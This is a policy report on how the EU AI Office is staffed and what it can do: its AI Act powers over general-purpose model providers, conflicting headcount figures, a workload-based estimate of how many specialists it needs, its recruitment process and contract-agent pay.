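# Technical staffing of the EU AI Office and its scientific panel of independent experts

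## What the AI Office must be able to do

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. It works under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Model developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents from them, test their models, require changes and impose fines. To use that power, the Commission needs people who can read a safety test, notice what it left out and, if necessary, run a better one.

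### Which models the law covers

Article 3(63) of the Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical indicator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the indicator is that training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute.

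Some of these models carry heavier duties because they pose systemic risk. Article 3(65), set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, ties this term to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the model. The European Commission's questions and answers describe it more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the harms the Commission had in mind when enforcement began, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear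 incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for general-purpose models, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may try to show, from the model's capabilities, that it presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Article 52 sets out the procedure for such arguments. It also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

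Classifying models requires technical work. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25). The Act counts cumulative compute, so the Office has to ask which training runs the provider included and which it left out. A challenge to the presumption is harder to judge, because the Office then has to assess what the model can do, and the compute figure can't settle that. Designating a model below the threshold is difficult for the same reason, and the burden is on the Commission.

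### What providers owe

A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 2 covers providers wherever they are based, so American and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones.

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative. According to the table in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the first two Article 53 duties, unless the model poses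 systemic risk.

Article 55 sets out the extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

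These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions special rules for models already on the market by then, and Article 111(3) gives their providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission has assessed as adequate, or by other adequate means. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending package commonly called the AI Omnibus, states in its recitals that these codes grant no presumption of conformity, so staff at the Office still have to examine what a signatory did.

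### From legal power to technical work

The Commission's powers over model providers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101. The Omnibus did not change these articles or Articles 51 to 55.

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission demand the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information needed to assess compliance. For a systemic-risk model, the important documents are accounts of safety tests: what the provider tried, what the model did and why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. If a model failed all 50 attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate could still be about 6% (with no successes, the usual 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). The result is also weak evidence of how the same model would perform with better tools, or after someone has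 trained away its tendency to refuse. A lawyer can confirm that the test is in the file, but judging whether it supports the provider's conclusion takes someone who has run similar tests.

The AI Office must be able to write precise requests for information. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the Commission asks only how a provider tested for cyber risk, it may get accurate generalities that it will struggle to call incomplete. A specialist would ask for the logs of a named test, the number of attempts per task, the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were active during the run. To ask for these, staff need to know which records a developer normally keeps. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends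 a request, in which its staff would talk with the people who built the model.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Office to evaluate a model either to assess compliance, where the documents and information requested under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Office must consult the AI Board first. The Commission may appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do the testing on its behalf.

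Under Article 92, the AI Office may request access to a model through an API (the interface through which software sends it prompts and receives answers) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An ordinary API shows the model's answers with the provider's filters in place, so it works well for testing the filters but poorly for learning what the model could do without them. The article does not mention model weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and whether the quoted phrase covers them is open to interpretation. The request must state its purpose and reasons, so the Office needs to know which experiment it wants to run before it asks. If it hires a contractor, it needs staff who can judge whether the evaluation is sound.

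*Article 93*, in the European Commission's text, allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", so it cannot use that power without the capacity to evaluate. The text sets no such condition for restriction or recall, requiring only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, but it is difficult to see the Commission pulling a major model from the market without test results to defend the decision.

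A provider can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Before it does so, someone has to judge whether the commitments would work. For example, a new filter may block every prompt in the Commission's test set but let through the same request in another language, and only new tests would show this.

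Finally, the Commission can fine providers. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of four things: infringed the Act, failed to answer an Article 91 request for information properly, ignored a measure under Article 93, or refused access for an evaluation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing a request for information is finable on its own. The provider has the right to see the preliminary findings and respond to them. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the technical record must withstand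 challenges from opposing experts as well as lawyers.

The 7% ceiling given in some press reports applies to other breaches. The encyclopaedia entry *European Artificial Intelligence Office* lists both figures, with 7% or €35 million applying only to practices that the Act prohibits outright.

### The Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission created it in January 2024 within its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT). The Act's definition of the Office, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Its specialists are therefore Commission staff, subject to Commission pay scales and hiring rules.

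The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- Regulation and Compliance
- AI Safety
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

The AI Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser and an adviser for international affairs. Verdict reports that Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, has been appointed to the scientific post.

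Most of these units promote AI research and the use of AI, while two do most of the enforcement against model providers. When the Office opened in 2024, Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* described the AI Safety unit as the one that identifies systemic risks and possible mitigations, and Regulation and Compliance as the one that coordinates the application of the Act and handles investigations and sanctions. A case against a provider needs both the first unit's understanding of the model and the second's knowledge of procedure. Around 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to a parliamentary reply that Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

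Several bodies work alongside the Office. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, coordinates national authorities and advises on how to apply the Act. The Advisory Forum collects technical expertise from industry, start-ups, universities, think tanks and civil society. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, researches questions for the Office, such as what counts as a general-purpose model, and helps run the scientific panel's secretariat.

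### How the Omnibus widened the task

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished application such as a chatbot. National authorities supervise most systems. The EU's Omnibus regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote Article 75 to give the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems from 2 August 2026.

One group consists of systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. If an unrelated retailer builds a customer-service bot on an OpenAI model, that bot stays with a national authority. The Omnibus also leaves to national authorities AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems of police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The other group consists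 of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The Office has powers over these systems that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter business premises, copy data and question staff. It can order a company to preserve documents, impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover and, if the company has not complied, recover the full cost of its enforcement work, including staff costs. It can reopen a case if a company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, whereas Article 93 has no such clause for models. It also applies the general scale of penalties in Article 99, so a single company could face the 3% ceiling for its model and the 7% ceiling for a prohibited feature in its chatbot.

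The tools also bring new work. Providers of high-risk systems in the Office's remit must report serious incidents to it. National authorities can ask it to look into a suspected infringement, and it then has four months to say whether it will act. The Commission must arrange pre-market assessments for those high-risk systems that need a third-party check, though notified bodies (approved private or public testing organisations) will carry them out. According to the recitals, the Commission may use information from a platform's Digital Services Act case in an AI Act case only if the company agrees, so two teams in the same department may each have to ask for the same evidence.

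Much of this load will arrive later, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over those providers; the Office's wider competence over systems; general transparency rules for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking synthetic content from older systems |
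| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses that Annex III lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The legislators recognised that a wider remit would require staff. Article 64 already required the Commission to develop EU expertise in AI through the Office, and a new third paragraph entitles the Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, without prejudice to the budgetary procedure. Recital 29 goes further and calls for enough permanent personnel with in-depth technical expertise. But recitals explain a law and are not binding, and the new paragraph, which is binding, mentions neither permanent staff nor a number.

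## Deciding how many technical staff are needed

The AI Office had 145 staff just before enforcement began, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The official counted 34 people in Regulation and Compliance (unit A2) and 38 in AI Safety (unit A3), the two enforcement units. Other figures published that summer range from 35 to 165, and some count unfilled posts.

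### Why the headcounts disagree

The earliest plan was for about 100 people, 80 of them from outside the Commission. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), an article by a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, dates the promise of 80 to December 2023. By May 2024 the plan had grown to more than 140 staff by the time the Office began work on 16 June, according to *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society Gazette, 2024).

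The Office had far fewer than that. Voss counted about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom about 30 were implementing the Act. A year after the launch, *The European AI Office*, on the EU's open-data portal, gave "more than 100 experts". By autumn 2025 the total was above 125, with plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have made about 160, but in July 2026 the Office was still about 15 short of that. Official pages can also be out of date. The European Commission's description of the Office still gave "more than 125" after 7 May 2026.

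Other figures for the AI Safety unit range from 36 to over 40. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, gave the figure of over 40 in her June 2026 parliamentary reply, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article from tportal that draws on Politico, gives 37. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) gives 71 for units A2 and A3 combined, one below the official's 72. These small differences, including the fall from "over 40" in June to 38 in July, could come from arrivals and departures or from whether trainees and seconded staff are counted.

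The number 38 can be confusing because it is both the size of the AI Safety unit and the number of extra posts the Commission has proposed. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, an Associated Press story, describes the EU as already expanding the Office by 38 people, but Soares, writing a day earlier, makes clear that these posts depend on the 2027 budget. They are probably the "approximately 40" posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call for contract agents, who are Commission employees on fixed-term contracts. The number, year and budget condition all match.

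*The Enforcement Desk* (Nair, 2026) gives a total of about 165 after the new recruitment, but cites no source. The figure appears to be the old count of 125 plus the 40 planned posts. Adding those posts to the July count would give about 185.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 100, of whom 80 from outside | Plan for the whole Office | Voss, for the 80 |
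| May 2024 | Over 140 | Plan for the whole Office | Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | About 85 | Staff in post, about 30 of them on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Staff in post | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Staff in post; 35 more planned by year end | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140, including over 40 | Staff in post; the 40 are in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
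| 28 July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety unit | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145, including 34 and 38 | Staff in post; Regulation and Compliance, then AI Safety | Soares |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | Proposed posts, reported as people already joining | McNeil |
| August 2026 | About 165 | Apparently an old total plus planned posts | Nair |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Planned contract posts, mainly in the two enforcement units | European Commission |

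The 30 July row is the best one to use for most purposes because it comes from the Commission, lists the units separately and counts actual rather than planned staff.

### How many of them are technical

The best evidence on technical staff is Virkkunen's reply to Parliament that most of the AI Safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". If "most" means at least 20 of the unit's 38 people, the documented minimum is about 14% of the Office. If everyone in the unit is technical, the share is 26%. Technical specialists in other units would raise the share, but the Commission's page lists technology specialists alongside lawyers, economists, policy specialists and assistants without giving a number for any of them.

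The term "technical background" also covers people with very different skills. It includes both a former network engineer who now drafts guidelines and a researcher who has built tests for biological risk, but only the researcher could take over an evaluation at short notice. Counting by job title, Transformer reports that 27 technology specialists were recruited through two hiring rounds in 2024, but this figure counts hires, and some people have since left. A range of 20 to 38 is about as precise as the evidence allows, and the lower end is better documented.

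The 40 posts for 2027 may not change the balance. The Commission is recruiting technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, and has not fixed how many of each it will hire. If the posts were split equally, ten would go to technology specialists.

### Where the posts come from

A Commission department can fill roles by moving its own staff, obtaining permanent posts through the annual budget, or paying for temporary staff from the administrative part of a spending programme. The AI Office's expansion relies mostly on temporary staff paid for by Digital Europe, a programme that funds the development and use of digital technology.

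The Commission estimates that the new tasks under its November 2025 Omnibus proposal need 53 full-time equivalents (each is one person working full time for a year). It would fill 15 of these by redeploying existing staff and add the other 38. The Council of the EU has published the proposal's financial statement, which contains these figures.

The 15 are:

- five permanent officials
- about five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise
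- three contract agents to set up and run a sandbox, a supervised environment for testing new AI systems, in 2028
- two people with IT and administrative profiles to manage case-handling tools

Nobody on that list is described as a model evaluator. The Commission also concedes that its staff are already "fully allocated" to implementing the Act, so redeploying any of them leaves their current work short of staff.

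For 2027 the statement sets aside €4.858 million for 48 external staff (the 38 new ones and ten of the redeployed), or about €101,000 each. The five officials cost €0.94 million, or €188,000 each. These temporary staff are therefore much cheaper than officials, and the Commission can hire them without asking for more permanent posts. Including other expenses, the whole package costs €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. For comparison, Transformer puts the Office's funding at €46.5 million, citing the Center for Future Generations, a think tank.

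The Commission plans to pay for all of this from existing funds. The 2026 costs would come from Digital Europe's administrative budget and most of the 2027 costs from the programme's budget line for AI, so a few million euros that might have gone to AI projects would pay for supervision instead.

The statement justifies all 53 posts by the Office's wider remit over AI systems and includes no extra resources for supervising models. But the tasks in the recruitment call include running "model and system evaluations" and developing tools to measure the systemic risks of general-purpose models, so the new specialists would probably work on both models and systems. The estimate was also based on the Omnibus as the Commission proposed it. The final law left more kinds of system with national authorities than the proposal did, which should reduce the Office's workload somewhat.

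### What "subject to budget availability" means for 2027

Under the recruitment call, the 40 posts depend on the outcome of two negotiations, and the Commission may "adjust, postpone or cease recruitment" accordingly.

Parliament and the Council have to adopt the EU's 2027 budget before the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission presents draft budget plan for 2027*. If they miss that date, the EU treaties let the institutions spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, which covers existing salaries but leaves little room for new posts. The EU's seven-year financial framework for 2028 to 2034 also matters for people hired in 2027, because their first contracts last one year. Someone who starts in June 2027 would be paid from the next framework from January 2028.

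In that framework, the Commission has asked for 2,500 more staff across the EU's authorities, citing shortages in fields including IT security and AI, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. The Commission also says an earlier 5% staff cut has limited its ability to act. An AI Office manager can't assume that any of the 2,500 will go to the office.

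The 40 posts are still only a request, although there is a recruitment list for them. The call closed on 8 September 2026, and the Commission can test and interview candidates before it knows how many it can afford to hire. But candidates who pass the tests are not guaranteed a job, and good ones may take other offers in the meantime.

The timetable has already slipped once. The Commission's financial statement budgeted six months' pay for the 48 external staff in 2026, so it expected them from about the middle of the year. At the end of July, the 38 new posts were still a proposal. If the funding is approved, filling 40 posts in 2027 would require a net gain of more than three people a month. The Office grew at about that rate between December 2024 and July 2026, from 85 to 145 people, so the plan is feasible if departures don't rise.

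### A staffing estimate from the workload

The Commission's figure of 53 comes with a list of tasks but no volume of work. The number of AI systems in scope appears in the financial statement only as an indicator to track later. For models, a rough estimate is easy enough to set up:

specialists needed = providers × releases per provider per year × person-weeks per release ÷ working weeks per specialist per year

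This estimate covers **10 providers**. Soares names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the code of practice, X as a signatory of its safety and security chapter only, and Meta as having refused to sign. tportal adds the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some of the ten may have no systemic-risk model on the EU market, and other providers may have one.

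**Releases: 3 a year each.** This is an assumption, and it counts only releases that change a model enough to need a fresh look.

Suppose that reading the provider's safety documents takes 1.5 person-weeks for each of the four main risk areas, which range from chemical and biological incidents to harmful manipulation, or 6 person-weeks in total. Suppose also that the AI Office runs its own evaluation of one release in five, and that each evaluation takes eight people five weeks, or 40 person-weeks. Each release then requires an average of 6 + 40/5 = 14 person-weeks.

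**Working weeks: 30.** Leave, illness and training reduce a year to about 42 weeks, and guidelines, standards and meetings take roughly 30% of those.

The result is 10 × 3 × 14 ÷ 30 = 14 specialists. The person-week figures are guesses, and anyone with access to real case records should replace them. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Assumption | Starting value | Low value | Specialists | High value | Specialists |
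|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 10 | 6 | 8 | 15 | 21 |
| Releases per provider | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 28 |
| Share of releases the Office evaluates | 1 in 5 | None | 6 | All | 46 |
| Person-weeks per evaluation | 40 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 22 |
| Working weeks per specialist | 30 | 35 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The number of staff needed depends most on the share of releases that the Office evaluates itself, which the Office chooses. A regulator that only reads documents could in theory manage with six specialists, while one that repeats every provider's tests needs 46. People who agree on the number of models and the pace of new releases can therefore still differ by a factor of eight on staffing if they disagree about how far to trust the providers' own tests.

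Investigations require additional staff. If each open case occupies three specialists full time, two cases add six people and bring the starting estimate to 20, the documented minimum for the AI Safety unit. So the Office could probably run a selective regime with its current staff, but with very little spare capacity.

Averages also understate the number of staff needed. Specialists can't freely substitute for one another, since a cyber expert is not much use on a virology test. Having two people in each of the four risk areas, so that they can check each other's work and cover absences, would take eight specialists, plus the engineers who maintain the test environment. Providers may also release models within weeks of each other, and if an evaluation is three months late, the provider may already have replaced the model. Contractors can do some of the work at peak times, but staff still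 have to specify and check it.

The estimate covers technical work on models only. It leaves out lawyers, managers and the AI systems that the Omnibus handed to the Office.

### Voss's 200 and the Commission's view

In December 2024 Voss called for more than 200 staff in units A2 and A3 by the end of 2025. In July 2026 the two units had 72. If the AI Office filled all 40 of the 2027 posts and nobody left, they would have 112, a little over half of his target, two years after his deadline.

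Voss took the number from the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 staff by the same date, rather than from an estimate of the workload. He argued that the AI Act deserved equal ambition. He also pointed to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which by his account had over 150 staff and no law to enforce. These comparisons show that governments can build teams of this size, but they are weaker evidence that the AI Office needs one, because policing online platforms may not resemble testing models. If half of his 200 were specialists, they could evaluate every release from ten providers with six releases a year each, which takes 92 people by the formula above. That is much more thorough than reading documents and testing a sample, and Voss would presumably say he wants that thoroughness.

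Others give similar numbers for supervising the most powerful models alone. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, puts the probable need at more than 150 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech item, reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. The estimate comes close to that, at 138 specialists, only if there are 15 providers with six releases each and every release is evaluated. The figure of 160 is easier to justify if it includes lawyers and support staff, or if the think tanks expect the market to grow a great deal by 2030.

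The Commission maintains that it can do the job. In the financial statement it described staff levels in November 2025 as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision", conceding that the wider remit needs more people but implying that supervising models does not. Virkkunen took a similar line in June 2026. Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models, after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. She gave the headcount and the unit's technical backgrounds in reply, and noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the department. These details are relevant, but they don't show how many models the unit can examine in a year, or how thoroughly, which would settle the argument with Voss.

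Voss remains unconvinced, and by early October 2026 he was saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the new powers, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. By the estimate, evaluating every release from four providers and reading the documents of the other six would take 22 specialists, or 28 with two investigations open. The Office may have 20 to 38 specialists, which would be enough if the true number is near the middle of that range.

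This approach leaves everything else thinly covered. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted by Dagens PS, warns the Commission against devoting all its supervisory resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make the headlines. If 28 specialists worked on models, the Office would also have few people left for the AI systems it took over on 2 August 2026.

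## Recruiting and keeping machine-learning specialists

The AI Office hires most of its technology specialists as contract agents, starting with a one-year contract that it can extend to six years in total. Its latest call for candidates covers the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027.

### From application to contract

To apply under the European Commission's July 2026 call, candidates fill in a form for the AI Office, choosing one of four profiles. They also register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) in CAST, a permanently open database of candidates for contract agent jobs. The AI Office selects only people who are in that database.

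The European Commission (2026) describes the later steps more fully in a notice for a legal officer in the same Office. Together, the two documents give this sequence:

1. The candidate sends the form and registers with EPSO.
2. When a post opens, the Office searches the forms for its "best matches".
3. It may ask those people to sit the CAST test, a computer-based multiple-choice exam. Candidates need a pass before they can start work, but not when they apply.
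4. A selection panel interviews the best candidates in English, and possibly in a second official language.
5. The chosen candidate supplies proof of qualifications and has a medical check before recruitment.

A multiple-choice exam can't show whether someone is able to design a good safety test, so the interview has to establish that.

Candidates must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another (levels C1 and B2 on the European scale, according to the legal officer's notice). Most European researchers can meet this requirement with their own language and English. The work is in Brussels, and conflict-of-interest rules apply, which matters to anyone who holds shares in an AI company. The first nine months of the twelve-month contract are probation, so a specialist who leaves a permanent job for the post has only three months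 left on the contract after passing probation.

### Ten kinds of technology specialist

The call divides technology specialists into ten sub-profiles. The last column below is an inference from the Office's duties under the Act.

| Sub-profile | Skills in the call | Probable use |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Language models, agents, large-scale training | Understanding how a provider built its model |
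| AI software engineering | Complex AI systems, machine-learning operations | Building and running the test environment |
| Sociotechnical research | Experiments and surveys on risks to society | Measuring manipulation and other effects on users |
| AI security | Protection of model weights, security audits, offensive cyber capability | Checking a provider's cybersecurity and testing cyber risk |
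| AI safety | Model evaluations, red-teaming, interpretability, jailbreaks | Designing evaluations and judging those of providers |
| Technical project management | Coordination of complex AI projects | Keeping an evaluation on schedule |
| Audit and compliance | Audits against legal requirements, gap analysis | Comparing a provider's files with its duties |
| Risk areas | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation | Judging whether a test result points to real danger |
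| AI infrastructure | Chips, training hardware, supply chains | Checking training-compute figures |
| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, economics, game theory | Working out which models will need attention next |

Red-teaming is another name for adversarial testing, and interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model.

About six of the ten would work directly on tests, while the others would plan the work, check documents or follow the market. The list is sensible for a supervisor but long for the number of posts. If the 2027 posts were split equally among the four profiles, the Office would gain only one technology specialist for each row of the table, and no new recruit could check another's work in the same field. The call welcomes people with a mix of skills, and the Office will probably have to favour them.

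### What changed after the first call

The Commission first advertised for technology specialists in March 2024. The University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024) reproduces that announcement, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the requirements. (The latter gives a deadline of 27 March without a year, so it's easy to mistake for a newer call, but it also says that interviews would run until autumn 2024.)

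| | March 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical profiles | One, from research scientists to hardware specialists | Ten sub-profiles |
| Minimum for technology specialists | Master's degree and one year of technical experience | No particular degree or number of years |
| Writing rules | Codes of practice for model providers | Procedures and policy for enforcement |
| Enforcement | Evaluations and investigations of models | The same, plus AI systems and joint investigations with member states |
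| Recruited alongside | Administrative assistants | Legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals |
| Expected start | From autumn 2024 | During 2027 |

The first specialists joined while the Office still had to help write its rulebook, whereas the next ones would join case teams. The Office has also relaxed its formal requirements. Contract agents at this level must still have completed a university course of at least three years, but a good engineer with only a bachelor's degree is now eligible. This change is useful because employers in this field can learn more from a candidate's record of building and testing models than from a second degree.

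### Delay, nationality and a small pool

The March 2024 recruitment round was slow. The call was open from 7 to 27 March, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). On 12 December, more than eight months after the deadline, the Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) still described the posts as "currently undergoing recruitment". At the same pace, some people who applied by 8 September 2026 would still be waiting in late May 2027.

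In autumn 2025, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications to the AI Office were pending. Slow hiring is likely to lose the strongest candidates first, because they have the most offers.

Nationality narrows the choice further. The citizenship rule excludes British, American, Indian and Chinese researchers unless they also hold an EU passport, and Transformer reports pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among those who remain. The evidence for this pressure is weaker. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required a balance and attributed the pressure to "an implicit political desire". In its July 2026 notice, the Commission encourages applications from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland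 and Sweden, but says it reserves no posts by nationality and recruits on merit. Managers may still feel pressure to balance nationalities.

Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, argued that the pool of European AI talent would be very small even if the Office could hire more people. She said many in-demand Europeans move to the United States for higher pay or settle in cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam. The Office therefore has to find people with rare skills and EU passports who are willing to live in Brussels, and then keep them interested for most of a year.

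Complaints about staffing continued into 2026. On 18 May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports. In late September, the *New York Times* found that the Office was still building the technical know-how it needs for enforcement, according to Uuk's summary.

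### What a specialist earns

EU pay scales are public, so a candidate can work out an offer in advance. The Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025) lists the basic monthly salaries. Technology specialists are in function group IV, the highest for contract agents. The European Defence Agency, for example, sets grades in this group by experience, with grade 13 for less than five years, grade 14 for five to 17 years, and grade 16 for 17 years or more (*Remuneration*, 2025).

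The table estimates take-home pay for a single person without children who moves to Brussels from another EU country. It includes an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic salary (EU Jobs Aggregator, *How EU Salaries Work*) and deducts a pension contribution of 14.1%, which is the rate from 1 July 2026 according to the staff union Union Syndicale (2026). EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax. Its rates rise in bands from 8% to 45%, but it applies only after pension and other deductions, so at grade 13 it comes to about 6% of basic salary. The column for tax and smaller contributions is approximate.

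| Monthly amounts | Grade 13 | Grade 14 | Grade 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic salary, first step | €4,449 | €5,034 | €6,445 |
| Expatriation allowance | + €712 | + €805 | + €1,031 |
| Pension contribution | − €627 | − €710 | − €909 |
| EU tax and smaller contributions (estimate) | − €380 | − €430 | − €690 |
| **Take-home pay, rounded** | **€4,150** | **€4,700** | **€5,900** |

These figures are close to the examples in the 2024 call, which gave about €4,180 a month for someone with two years of experience and €4,670 for someone with more than five, though those examples used an older pay scale and assumed the person lived with a partner. Union Syndicale expects pay to rise by more than 3% at the end of 2026, backdated to 1 July, which would add about €125 a month at grade 13. A Belgian national recruited in Brussels would normally not receive the expatriation allowance.

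The scale rewards family circumstances more than skill. In the 2024 examples, moving from two years of experience to more than five added €490 a month, while two children under six added €1,500. Part of the reason is that each dependent child brings €527 a month, before any help with education, according to *Remuneration* (2025) from Fusion for Energy, the EU's nuclear fusion agency. The package can therefore suit a mid-career parent of two quite well. It is least attractive to single researchers in their late twenties, a description that fits many of the people who run model evaluations. If the AI Office assigns grades as the Defence Agency does, it would also start an engineer with 15 years of experience in the same grade as one with six.

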